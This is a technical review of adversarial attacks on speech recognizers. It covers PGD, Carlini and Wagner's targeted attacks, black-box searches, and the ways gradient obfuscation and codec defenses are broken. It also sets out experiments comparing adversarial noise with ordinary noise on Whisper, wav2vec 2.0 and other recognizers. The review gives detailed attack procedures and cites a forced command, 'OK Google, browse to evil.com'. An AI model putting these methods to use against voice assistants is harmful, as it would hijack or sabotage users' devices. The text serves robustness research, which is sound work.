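Noise tests and room tests measure the damage that typical sounds do. An attack experiment takes one recognizer and one recording, and searches for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit. A perturbation that spoils the transcript proves that the recognizer can fail within that limit, but the search may miss such a perturbation or find one that isn't the most damaging.

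### Raising the loss in small steps

In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript counts as a success. Word error rate (WER) can't guide the search, because it stays the same under nearly all tiny changes to the audio and then jumps when a word flips. The attacker uses the recognizer's training loss L instead, which usually changes gradually. For a recording x with the correct transcript y, the problem is to

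maximize L(x + δ, y), with no sample of δ larger than c

Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this approximately. (The name comes from minimization, but here the steps go uphill.) The attacker starts with a perturbation of zero or a little random noise and computes the gradient g of the loss at the perturbed recording. For every sample, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves each sample of δ by a small fixed amount a in that direction, and sets any sample that has passed the cap back to the cap. This last operation is the projection. In symbols,

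new δ = clip(δ + a × sign(g), from −c to c)

The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the procedure tens or hundreds of times.

Suppose the cap is 100 on the 16-bit scale and the step is 10. If the perturbation of one sample is at 95 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 105 and the projection brings it back to 100. If the gradient later turns negative, the perturbation moves down to 90. A single step of 100 would have set the direction of every sample's perturbation at the start, with no later changes.

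If the limit applies to the total energy, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. For example, when the perturbation's L2 norm is 1.25 times the limit, the attacker multiplies every sample by 0.8. *TransferBreaker* combines the two kinds of limit by setting the cap on each sample according to how loud the speech is, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at 27 dB or more.

The loss is only a proxy for WER. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, attacked Whisper through its training loss, which leaves out the further errors that one early mistake can cause in use. Still, perturbations of at most a thousandth of the recording's peak raised the WER of a small Whisper model from 5% to 38%.

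### Forcing a chosen sentence

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner looked for the quietest perturbation that makes a recognizer write a chosen sentence t, letter for letter. Their recognizer was DeepSpeech, a recurrent network with a CTC output. Gradient descent can't handle the requirement directly, since the output either is the sentence or isn't. They replaced it with a penalty:

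minimize |δ|² + k × L(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ at most τ

The first term is the energy of the perturbation, and k sets how much weight the target sentence gets relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. The limit τ starts large. Each time the recognizer outputs the target sentence exactly, the attacker lowers τ and tries again, until the attacker finds no further solution.

For each of 100 recordings, Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong sentences at random and tried to make the recognizer output each one. Every attempt succeeded. The peak of the perturbation was on average 31 dB below the peak of the speech. This figure compares peaks, so it is not an SNR. An earlier attack, Houdini, could only make a recognizer output phrases that sounded similar to the original.

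Forcing a recognizer to output a chosen sentence is still harder than causing errors. An untargeted attack succeeds if the recognizer outputs anything other than the correct transcript, whereas a targeted attack has to get every word of the chosen sentence right. If an attacker could force each word of a ten-word sentence with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the whole sentence would be right only about 60% of the time.

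The noise levels that Carlini and Wagner needed are consistent with this. Each additional character in the target required about 0.1 dB more noise, so 50 more characters would require about 5 dB more. Starting from classical music, which contains no speech sounds to reuse, they needed more steps, and the peak of the perturbation was only 20 dB below that of the music. Making the recognizer output nothing was easiest, with peaks more than 45 dB below the speech. This partly explains why they also found longer recordings easier to turn into a given sentence. In a long recording, the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and keep those that roughly do, whereas a short recording requires new ones.

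Some of the noise added by minimizing the CTC loss is unnecessary. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already writes "ABCX", lowering the loss also makes the "A" more certain, which doesn't change the transcript. Carlini and Wagner designed a second loss that ignores a letter once it has the highest score. This lowered the noise's average peak from −31 to −38 dB, but the recognizer then reliably produced the target sentence only if it picked the best symbol at each moment. With a decoder that compares many candidate transcripts, the result often only partly matched the target.

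Olivier and Raj found that the usual targeted attack struggled against Whisper because the first token hardly moved towards the target, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss. A wrong first token probably leads the decoder away from the target, even if the attacker has prepared the rest well. On one Whisper model, the targeted attack took about 25 minutes per recording and PGD took 2.

A slight change to the recording can also stop the recognizer from producing the target sentence, because the attacker has reduced the perturbation until it only just works. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to change the transcripts of normal recordings was enough to do this. They could make a perturbation survive such noise by making it about 10 dB louder, and survive MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder.

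Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* that changing how the computer rounds numbers can disrupt an attacker's target sentence without changing the audio. They attacked 100 recordings on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer with a CTC output, running in a 32-bit number format, and it produced all 100 target sentences exactly. When the same recognizer ran in a coarser 16-bit format, 83 of the transcripts differed from their targets by at least one error, while its WER on clean speech changed by only 0.01 points. This did not restore the correct transcripts, and most of the attacker's words remained, with a WER of 26% against the target sentences. In a German version of the test, perturbations computed for three number formats at once always succeeded.

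### Searching without the gradient

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient from the network's weights. One alternative is to estimate it by changing one sample at a time by a small amount h and seeing how the loss responds:

gradient at sample i ≈ [ L(x with sample i raised by h) − L(x) ] / h

A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient from one forward and backward pass through the network. Here each query gives only one entry of the gradient, so computing it for five seconds of audio takes 80,000 queries.

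In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked DeepSpeech by combining evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, with gradient estimation. They kept a population of altered copies of a recording and scored each by its loss for the target phrase. The best copies became parents, and each child took about half of its samples from each of two parents. The procedure then added random noise to some samples, mostly at high frequencies, where people hear less well. When the scores stopped improving, it added noise to more samples. Once the output was within two letters of the target, they switched to gradient estimation, measuring only 100 randomly chosen samples per round.

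After up to 3,000 rounds, 35 of 100 recordings gave the target exactly, although the targets were only two words long. On average the output was 2.3 letters away. Taori and colleagues describe the altered recordings as 94.6% similar to the originals, by which they mean a correlation. If the added noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of r corresponds to

SNR = 10 × log10( r² / (1 − r²) )

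which gives about 9 dB. The 99.9% that they list for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack gives 27 dB. The black-box attack thus added about 18 dB more noise for shorter targets and a lower success rate. It also had an advantage that users of a speech service may lack, because it read the recognizer's output scores. If the attacker sees only text, most small changes to the audio produce no visible response.

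*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) ran an evolutionary search against the smallest Whisper model, using only the model's transcripts. The recordings were of a synthetic voice reading short sentences, and any change to the transcript counted as success. When the search blended random noise into the waveform, it succeeded for 99% of the sentences, but it used about 7,000 queries per sentence and ruined the sound. PGD succeeded every time with 200 steps and did far less damage to the audio.

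The same evolutionary search did much better when it altered the speech synthesizer's internal description of each speech sound. It changed 98% of the transcripts with about 5,000 queries, and the voice still sounded natural. But this method changes the pronunciation, so the recognizer may sometimes have correctly transcribed the altered voice. It is unclear whether this happened, because listeners rated how meaningful the speech was but did not write down the words. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also searches in learned speech features and converts the result back into sound, to make attacks work on recognizers that the attacker can't inspect.

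### Seven recognizers compared in 2022

Early attack papers mostly tested one or two recognizers. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran the same attacks on seven, all trained on LibriSpeech. Two had attention decoders, one built from Transformers and the other from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Two more combined the encoders of those recognizers with a CTC output. The last three were versions of wav2vec 2.0. In the table, the targeted attack is Carlini and Wagner's, and the evolutionary search is untargeted, with noise at about 20 dB.

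| Recognizer | Clean WER | Targeted success | SNR of targeted attack | WER under evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours of transcripts | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
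| wav2vec 2.0, large | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

On the five Transformer-based recognizers (wav2vec 2.0 is also Transformer-based), the attacker could force an entire sentence every time with noise at 32 to 40 dB. The evolutionary search was allowed much louder noise and only had to cause errors, but it raised WER by just 7 to 20 points. Access to the gradient therefore matters far more than a few extra decibels. A third attack used no information about the recognizer and removed the weakest frequency components of the recording. It had little effect unless the change was louder than 20 dB below the speech, which made it easy to hear.

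Whether the LSTM or the Transformer recognizers look more robust evidently depends on the attack, so neither ranking establishes their true robustness. The older LSTMs seem more robust in the table, but with PGD the Transformers made fewer errors. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal.

Newer results support that caution. Pizarro and colleagues, who based their attack code on this comparison, made recognizers with recurrent layers and an attention decoder output the target sentence for 99 or 100 out of 100 recordings. The noise was still fairly loud, at a segmental SNR of 13 to 17 dB. Their recognizers and target sentences differed from those in the 2022 study, so the reason for the higher success rate is unclear, but resisting a third of targeted attacks is not a general property of recurrent attention models. The success rate on Whisper was 92% to 100%. Neither study included an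 RNN-T.

### When an attack fails

PGD and the targeted attack both depend on a useful gradient. If part of the system rounds its input to fixed levels, its output changes only in jumps. The gradient is zero between them and gives the attacker no information about the next one. In very deep networks, the gradient can also be a poor guide to how the loss changes a little further from the current input. Researchers call these problems gradient obfuscation. Olivier and Raj suggest that it may explain why attention models did better than CTC models under PGD, since the decoder makes the network deeper.

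Prescott and colleagues demonstrated the problem with neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound. They passed the audio through a codec before recognition, hoping compression would remove the perturbation. A codec replaces each internal vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny change to the audio usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

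A standard way around this is to run the real codec forwards but compute the gradient as if the codec passed the sound through unchanged. With a cap of 0.005, this attack left Whisper's WER at about 7%, close to its level on clean speech, with each of the three codecs in the main comparison. The search must have been at fault, because plain PGD, computed without any knowledge of the codec and with a cap five times smaller, had produced WERs of 9% to 11% in the same settings. An attacker who knows more and may add more noise should not do worse.

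Prescott and colleagues then replaced the hard choice of a codebook entry with a weighted average during the search. The weight of entry j falls with its squared distance d from the vector:

weight of j = exp(−d(j) / T) / sum over all entries of exp(−d / T)

Suppose two entries are at squared distances of 1 and 2. With T = 1 their weights are 73% and 27%, so a small movement of the vector changes the average and the gradient is informative. With T = 0.1 the nearer entry has over 99.99% of the weight, which is nearly the original hard choice. The attack lowered T gradually from 1 to 0.1, and the final test always used the real codec. This attack raised the loss much further than the earlier method and generally caused the most errors of the three attacks. The recognizer, the codecs and the caps were the same, so much of the apparent robustness came from a poor gradient. Even this attack may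 not have found the worst perturbation, because the team did not tune it for each codec.

### Predicting the next words

PGD needs the complete recording, so it can't disturb speech while a person is still talking. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to get around this. Their attacker transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech with a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer and has Llama 3, a general language model, predict how the sentence will continue. A separate small network takes the sound and the text and produces three seconds of perturbation for the speech that comes next. Xie and colleagues trained this network in advance to raise the recognizer's CTC loss, so it doesn't have to search for a perturbation for each recording.

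With one second of listening and no delay, the attack raised the recognizer's WER from 2.1% to 35.6% at an SNR of 20 dB. White noise at the same level changed the WER by less than 0.2 points. The same network without text raised it to 15.2%. The WER covers the whole utterance, although the attacker altered only three seconds of it.

The text gives a much smaller advantage under realistic timing. Averaged over the four listening times, the WER with no delay was 27.9% with the text and 15.6% without it. These figures were 19.2% and 17.1% with a half-second delay, and 17.0% and 14.2% with a one-second delay. The attack takes about 0.6 seconds to compute, so the figures with a delay are the relevant ones for live speech.

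It is also uncertain whether the forecast helps because its predictions are correct. When Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming words, the WER without delay was lower at every listening time, for example 23.5% compared with 35.6% for the forecast. They conclude that the forecast does not have to match what the person says.

They also report that their attack beat PGD, which reached only 17.0% in the one-second setting despite having the complete recording. They take this as evidence that language knowledge is valuable. But PGD could have produced any perturbation of the same window at the same SNR, including the network's, so its lower score means that the search stopped well short of the worst case. The experiment shows that a trained network can cause many errors quickly, but it provides little evidence about how many errors an attacker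 with time to search could cause.

### The kinds of error

Ordinary noise often causes dropped words and local confusions, such as "assumes under seats" for "soon undeceived". Direct comparisons with attacks are scarce. *TransferBreaker* measures WER both in babble and under attack, but describes the types of error only for the attack, so the evidence that the errors differ in type comes mostly from examples.

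Attacks on CTC recognizers mostly cause local errors too, even when the WER is very high. In one example from *TransferBreaker*, the three Polish words "zbiory byty obfite" became the five fragments "z biory ble o bfte", a WER of 167%. A CTC recognizer can't produce text indefinitely, because it outputs at most one symbol per encoder vector, but this limit is high. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output 50 characters per second, the most its design allows, with perturbation peaks 18 dB below those of the speech.

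The evolutionary search through speech sounds also produced mostly local errors, although Whisper has an attention decoder. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues report that "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" became "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". Someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to suspect an attack.

PGD can make Whisper produce much longer errors. When the perturbation corrupts the encoder's output, the decoder may repeat a phrase over and over or write fluent sentences unrelated to the speech. *TransferBreaker* reports a WER of 164% for Arabic, mostly from inserted words. In tests by Barański and colleagues, ordinary noise 18 dB louder than these perturbations hardly ever caused such errors unless the recording also contained long stretches without speech.

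Whisper's language detection is another weak point. A multilingual Whisper model first detects the language being spoken, and the result affects the rest of its output. Olivier and Raj used PGD to change only the detected language, which is a much easier target than a sentence because it is a single choice from a fixed list. For languages with little training data, the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the real language and the attacker's chosen language. Olivier and Raj did not test whether ordinary noise can also cause Whisper to detect the wrong language.

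The clearest sign of an attack is that the recognizer outputs a sentence someone chose in advance. Ordinary noise can produce a stock phrase, but nothing in it directs the output towards a particular sentence.

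## Experiments that test both kinds of noise on the same recognizers

Only a few teams have tested ordinary and adversarial noise on the same recognizers. They agree that adversarial noise does far more damage than random noise of similar power, but they agree less on the size of the gap in decibels and on whether recognizers that handle ordinary noise well also handle adversarial noise well.

### RNN-T, Conformer and wav2vec 2.0

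Yang and colleagues, at Amazon, used 2,000 recordings from the "dev-clean" part of LibriSpeech to test three recognizers: an RNN-T with a recurrent encoder, a Conformer and a recognizer with the wav2vec 2.0 architecture. They tested each one with Gaussian noise and two black-box attacks.

The first attack was an evolutionary search. The second estimated the gradient, not sample by sample but by stepping a small distance β in a random direction u of length 1:

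gradient ≈ [ L(x + βu) − L(x) ] / β × u

One such step measures only how the loss changes along the direction u, which is almost at right angles to the true gradient. To make the search manageable, the attack used a compact encoding of the speech from a wav2vec 2.0 encoder. Using this encoder may have given the attack an advantage against the wav2vec 2.0 recognizer.

Gaussian noise at an SNR of 10 dB raised the WER of the three recognizers by 0.38 to 0.42 percentage points. Adversarial noise at the same stated SNR raised it by 23.1 points on average. In a separate targeted test, the evolutionary attack produced "open the door" in 93% of attempts, and the gradient-estimating attack produced it in 75%.

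The three recognizers differed too little to rank. Yang and colleagues call the Conformer slightly more robust and cite increases of 25.3 points under the evolutionary attack and 21.3 under the other, but their wording leaves it unclear which recognizers these figures describe. If they are the Conformer's, its average increase is 23.3 points, slightly worse than the overall mean. If they describe the other two recognizers, the Conformer's average is about 22.8.

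The stated noise levels are harder to accept, because the attacks' cap of 0.01 per sample allows an SNR as low as 10 dB only for quiet speech. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.06, a perturbation that reaches the cap in every sample gives an SNR of 15.6 dB, and one spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 gives 20.3 dB. If the Gaussian noise was at 10 dB on such speech, it had at least 3.6 times the power of the adversarial noise, and the experiment understates the gap between their effects.

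However, the Gaussian noise may also have been quieter than stated. Żelasko and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is also 15.6 dB for such speech, and saw increases of 7.5 and 10 points on two other recognizers. An increase of 0.4 points at 10 dB would be surprisingly small by comparison. If Gaussian noise of the same power as the attack would have added 7.5 to 10 points, the attack did two to three times as much damage as random noise, instead of more than fifty times. The attack probably still did more damage than random noise, but how much more is uncertain.

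### Whisper in white noise and under attack

Olivier and Raj ran a cleaner comparison on Whisper, using 75 recordings from LibriSpeech test-clean and setting the level of both kinds of noise by total power. The ordinary noise was white noise as strong as the speech, and the attack was 200-step PGD at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 and 40 dB. They also tested a Transformer recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained only on LibriSpeech.

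Because the two kinds of noise have very different levels here, it is more useful to compare the levels that cause the same WER. The last column gives the SNR at which PGD would cause the same WER as white noise at 0 dB, estimated from a straight line through the two PGD results.

| Recognizer | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD level with equal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
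| Whisper tiny, English | 39M | 3.4% | 89.6% | 99.0% | 87.8% | 39 dB |
| Whisper base, English | 74M | 3.0% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 81.7% | 48 dB |
| Whisper small, English | 244M | 1.9% | 46.1% | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43 dB |
| Whisper medium, English | 769M | 1.7% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 39.3% | 40 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 39M | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% | 42 dB |
| Whisper base | 74M | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 41 dB |
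| Whisper small | 244M | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 43 dB |
| Whisper medium | 769M | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 41 dB |
| Whisper large | 1,550M | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 41 dB |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 165M | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 30 dB |

The largest Whisper model gets about a third of the words wrong in white noise as loud as the speech, and about as many wrong under an adversarial perturbation with a ten-thousandth of that power. For eight of the nine Whisper models, the estimated difference in power between white noise and a perturbation that causes the same error rate is 39 to 43 dB, although their error rates in white noise range from 33% to 93%. The estimate for the English base model falls outside this range and is the least certain, because it relies on a perturbation level 8 dB below the quietest attack tested. The test used 75 recordings, or about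 1,500 words, so differences of a percentage point or two in error rate mean little.

The gap for the SpeechBrain recognizer is about 11 dB smaller than for most Whisper models because ordinary noise harms it more, not because it is safer from attack. In white noise it does much worse than the multilingual Whisper small, with 89.1% against 52.0%. Under PGD the two perform almost the same, with 63.2% against 61.5% at 40 dB and 75.9% against 75.4% at 35 dB.

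This pair is the best evidence in the study that a model can be robust to one kind of noise and not the other. Whisper's very large and varied training set evidently helped it cope with white noise but apparently gave it no protection against untargeted attacks. Model size, by contrast, seems to help with both. From Whisper tiny to Whisper large, WER falls by roughly 60 points in white noise and by about as much under PGD at 40 dB. Anyone who compared only Whisper models would conclude that the two kinds of robustness increase together.

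Olivier and Raj also ran PGD with a cap on the perturbation at each audio sample, and report average SNRs of 38 dB for a cap of 0.005 and 49 dB for 0.0015. These look like ratios of peak amplitudes, because both correspond to speech with a peak of about 0.4. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.06, a perturbation that stayed at the cap throughout would give SNRs of about 22 and 32 dB, respectively. These results therefore cannot be added to the table.

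Olivier and Raj used a targeted attack to try to make the recognizers transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The attack succeeded on all 17 with SpeechBrain, on 76% to 100% with the English-only Whisper models and on 53% to 82% with the multilingual ones. Multilingual training may help against targeted attacks, though a single recording changes each rate by about 6 percentage points. The perturbations for the two largest multilingual models were also louder, at 27 and 30 dB on average.

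The attack on Whisper's language detection needed even less noise. With 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB, Olivier and Raj made the multilingual medium model detect English, Tagalog or Serbian instead of the language spoken. They tested 100 sentences in each of seven languages. WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which have little training data, and in some cases reached 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For English and Italian, the attack added 16 to 60 percentage points to WER. A single perturbation designed to work on any recording, at almost 40 dB, added 20 to 40 points in every language.

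### A smaller gap for speech-like noise

The figure of about 40 dB is for white noise, and other experiments suggest that it does not apply to noise in general.

Prescott and colleagues provide a second measurement for noise with a flat spectrum. They took 1,000 recordings from test-clean, scaled each to a peak of 1, and added either uniform random noise or a PGD perturbation with the same cap on every sample.

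| Cap | Whisper base, random | Whisper base, PGD | wav2vec 2.0 base, random | wav2vec 2.0 base, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.3% | – | 3.9% | – |
| 0.0001 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 82.1% | 4.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

On both recognizers, the quietest adversarial perturbation did slightly more damage than the loudest random noise, whose cap was 200 times as high (46 dB). PGD may push most samples to the cap, whereas uniform noise spreads them below it, so the perturbation may have up to 4.8 dB more power at equal caps. Subtracting this leaves a gap of at least 41 dB. This agrees well with the Whisper results, although the damage was only a point or two here and tens of points there. First-order theory predicted a gap of 52 dB for ten seconds of audio.

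*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) makes a less exact comparison, with sound played through a loudspeaker. It reports that Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, produces much worse output with adversarial noise than with uniform noise of similar magnitude.

The results differ for speech-like noise. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) tested wav2vec 2.0 base and WavLM, a similar network whose pretraining includes overlapping voices. On 918 recordings from test-clean, they added babble, a competing talker or a PGD perturbation at five levels. One version of PGD raised the CTC loss, while the other did not use the transcript and pushed the encoder's final vectors as far as possible from their original values. The table shows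 the rise in WER in percentage points.

| SNR | Babble | Competing talker | WavLM, loss attack | WavLM, vector attack | wav2vec 2.0, loss attack | wav2vec 2.0, vector attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 72 | 100 | 84 | 94 | 76 | 96 |
| 10 dB | 11 | 46 | 46 | 83 | 23 | 90 |
| 20 dB | 1 | 10 | 20 | 47 | 5 | 51 |
| 30 dB | 0 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| 40 dB | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A competing talker at 10 dB harms recognition about as much as the vector attack at 20 dB, a gap of about 10 dB. For babble, the gap is roughly 13 to 23 dB, depending on the level and the recognizer. Much of the attack's 40 dB advantage over white noise may therefore come from how little white noise harms recognition at a given level.

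The attacks in this experiment were also too weak to show the worst case. For both recognizers, the competing talker caused more errors at 0 dB than either attack did at that level, although the attacker could have used the same voice. The true gap must therefore be larger than the one in the table.

The published increases for babble and for the competing talker are identical for the two recognizers at every level, so the table has only one column for each type of noise. Two different networks are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise, but they limited its standard deviation to 0.01, so it often could not reach the stated 0 or 10 dB. The noise added 4 points at both settings.

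A table of success rates in the same paper conflicts with the error rates for wav2vec 2.0. At 10 dB, it gives the loss attack a success rate of 100% and the vector attack 33%, although the error rates show the vector attack raising WER by 90 points. The two labels are probably swapped in one of the tables. Olivier and Raj's earlier paper, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, suggests that the error rates are labeled correctly. They attacked the vectors of a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder at 20 dB, and the resulting perturbations gave a recognizer fine-tuned from that encoder a WER of 96%.

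### Rankings that partly reverse

The experiments so far compare the damage that two kinds of noise do to one recognizer. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025) tested enough recognizers in *Speech Robust Bench* to compare their rankings under each kind of noise. Their benchmark contains 114 kinds of disturbance, including recorded noise, white noise, echo and special effects. It also includes PGD attacks computed for each recording at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB.

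They score ordinary disturbances and attacks on different scales. For an ordinary disturbance, they divide the rise in WER by an estimate of how much the disturbance spoils the sound:

score = rise in WER / (difficulty / 100)

For example, the WER of NVIDIA's Canary rose by 205 points on accented Spanish. The estimated difficulty was 29.3, so the score is 205 / 0.293, or about 700. For attacks, the reported result is the plain rise in WER, because each recognizer faces its own perturbations and the difficulty would differ between recognizers. Only the order of the recognizers can therefore be compared between the two tests. A score of 3 in noise and a rise of 60 points under attack, for instance, do not show a twentyfold difference.

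In the table, rank 1 means the least damage among nine leading English recognizers.

| Recognizer | Output | Rank, recorded noise | Rank, white noise | Rank, attack | Rise in WER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T | RNN-T | 3= | 1 | 7 | 69.1 |
| Canary | Attention | 5 | 2 | 6 | 61.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | Attention | 2 | 3 | 4 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet CTC | CTC | 3= | 4 | 8 | 71.2 |
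| Whisper medium | Attention | 1 | 5 | 5 | 56.6 |
| Whisper base | Attention | 6 | 6 | 9 | 88.5 |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 8 | 7 | 2 | 36.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | CTC | 7 | 8 | 3 | 41.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 9 | 9 | 1 | 31.1 |

Parakeet RNN-T is the best of the nine recognizers in white noise but the third worst under adversarial attack. The plain wav2vec 2.0 large is the worst in both kinds of ordinary noise and the best under attack. The rankings reverse only partly, since Whisper base does badly under attack and is mediocre in ordinary noise, and Whisper large does fairly well in both.

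Part of the reversal depends on the choice of recordings. The attack figures are averages over LibriSpeech and TEDLIUM, a collection of TED talks, where results for both are available. On LibriSpeech alone, the attack adds nearly the same amount for both models, 43.6 points for Whisper large and 44.3 for wav2vec 2.0 large. On the talks, it adds 63.6 points for Whisper and only 17.9 for wav2vec 2.0. The claim that wav2vec 2.0 withstands attacks better than Whisper large therefore depends entirely on the talks. Shah and colleagues note this difference between the collections but do not explain it.

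The averages may not cover the same recordings. Canary's average of 61.7 comes from LibriSpeech alone, and the detailed results contain no separate attack figures for Parakeet. On LibriSpeech, Canary still does worse than wav2vec 2.0 large, but about the same as another version of wav2vec 2.0.

In Spanish, Whisper large does better than wav2vec 2.0 large in white noise, in recorded noise and under the attack, which raises WER by 65 points for Whisper and 71 for wav2vec 2.0. A smaller Spanish wav2vec 2.0 resists the attack best, with a rise of 34 points, but it already gets 26% of the words wrong on clean speech.

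The most informative comparison may be between three versions of wav2vec 2.0 large, because they share an architecture, size and output layer and differ mainly in training. The noise scores below are for LibriSpeech, and lower figures are better within each column.

| Training audio | Score, recorded noise | Score, white noise | Rise under attack, LibriSpeech | Rise under attack, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
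| 960 hours | 14.4 | 28.2 | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| 60,000 hours, with self-training | 9.2 | 17.1 | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| 63,000 hours | 10.2 | 15.1 | 61.0 | 17.9 |

More training audio clearly improved results in ordinary noise. Under attack, it made results 14 to 17 points worse on LibriSpeech, and either worse or no better on the talks. This is stronger evidence for treating the two kinds of robustness separately than a comparison of wav2vec 2.0 with Parakeet, which differ in almost every way. It also fits the comparison of Whisper small with SpeechBrain, where a much larger training set helped only with white noise.

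### Whether CTC explains the resistance to attacks

Shah and colleagues grouped the recognizers by output and found that those with a CTC output had the smallest increases in WER under attack. They conclude that CTC recognizers withstand attacks better than those with attention decoders. But the CTC group consists largely of wav2vec 2.0 and related models, so the smaller increases could be due to something else those models share.

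The two Parakeet recognizers allow a better test of whether CTC gives protection. Both have 1.1 billion parameters, 64,000 hours of training audio and a Conformer-type encoder, but one has a CTC output and the other an RNN-T. The comparison shows no sign that CTC helps, since the attack adds 71.2 points to the CTC version's WER and 69.1 to the RNN-T's. Of the nine recognizers, only Whisper base does worse than the CTC version.

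Results for two other CTC recognizers support this. On the TED talks, the attack added only 17.9 points for wav2vec 2.0 large, but 51.5 for DeepSpeech and 53.1 for MMS, a multilingual recognizer built on the wav2vec 2.0 architecture. So neither CTC output nor that architecture is enough to produce the low figure. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, recognizers with attention decoders did better under PGD than those with CTC, the opposite of Shah and colleagues' ranking.

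The choice of attack may explain some of wav2vec 2.0's good results. Shah and colleagues attacked each recognizer by raising its training loss, which for wav2vec 2.0 is the CTC loss. Attacking the encoder's vectors does far more damage to wav2vec 2.0, if Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues labelled their error rates correctly.

An attack's settings matter as well as its objective. Arcos-Holzinger et al. and Shah et al. both tested the same published copy of wav2vec 2.0 base on LibriSpeech, using PGD at fixed total power. Averaged over 10 to 40 dB, the two attacks by Arcos-Holzinger et al. added about 8 and 38 points, while the attack by Shah et al. added 53.6. The teams used somewhat different selections of recordings, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. For comparison, the best and worst recognizers in the ranking of nine are 57 points apart.

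This does not settle whether wav2vec 2.0 is more robust than Parakeet. Shah and colleagues' attack was evidently the strongest of the three on wav2vec 2.0 base, so the CTC loss can be a usable target. A stronger attack might also raise the figures for Parakeet. The ranking covers only one attack, and the order might change with another.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison needs the same SNR for both kinds of noise, calculated in the same way and on the same recordings. Testing several SNRs is also better than testing one, because a single level can make the difference look huge or negligible. At 40 dB almost any ordinary noise is harmless, and at 0 dB both kinds can ruin the transcript.

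The adversarial perturbation and the random noise should also have the same spectrum. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of equal energy, and the random noise lowered estimated sound quality more. The perturbations avoided the lowest and highest frequencies, unlike the random noise. A comparison with white noise can't separate the effect of choosing better frequencies from the effect of aiming the perturbation at a particular recognizer.

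An experiment could separate them by randomizing the perturbation's phases, which determine how its waves line up, while keeping its energy the same in every frequency band and short stretch of time. The result would sound much like the original and hide the same parts of the speech. If the recognizer then transcribed the recording correctly, the damage must have come from the exact waveform. None of the experiments above included this control. Babble and competing talkers are closer to the spectrum of speech than white noise is, but an attacker's perturbation need not have that spectrum.

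Finally, every recognizer needs an attack that is strong against it in particular, because using identical settings for all of them favours any recognizer on which those settings happen to work badly. An experimenter can attack both the loss and the encoder's vectors, from several starting points, and keep the most damaging result for each recording. The number of steps should increase until the damage stops growing. Including the ordinary noise among the starting points guarantees that the final attack does at least as much damage as that noise.

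## Listening tests with people

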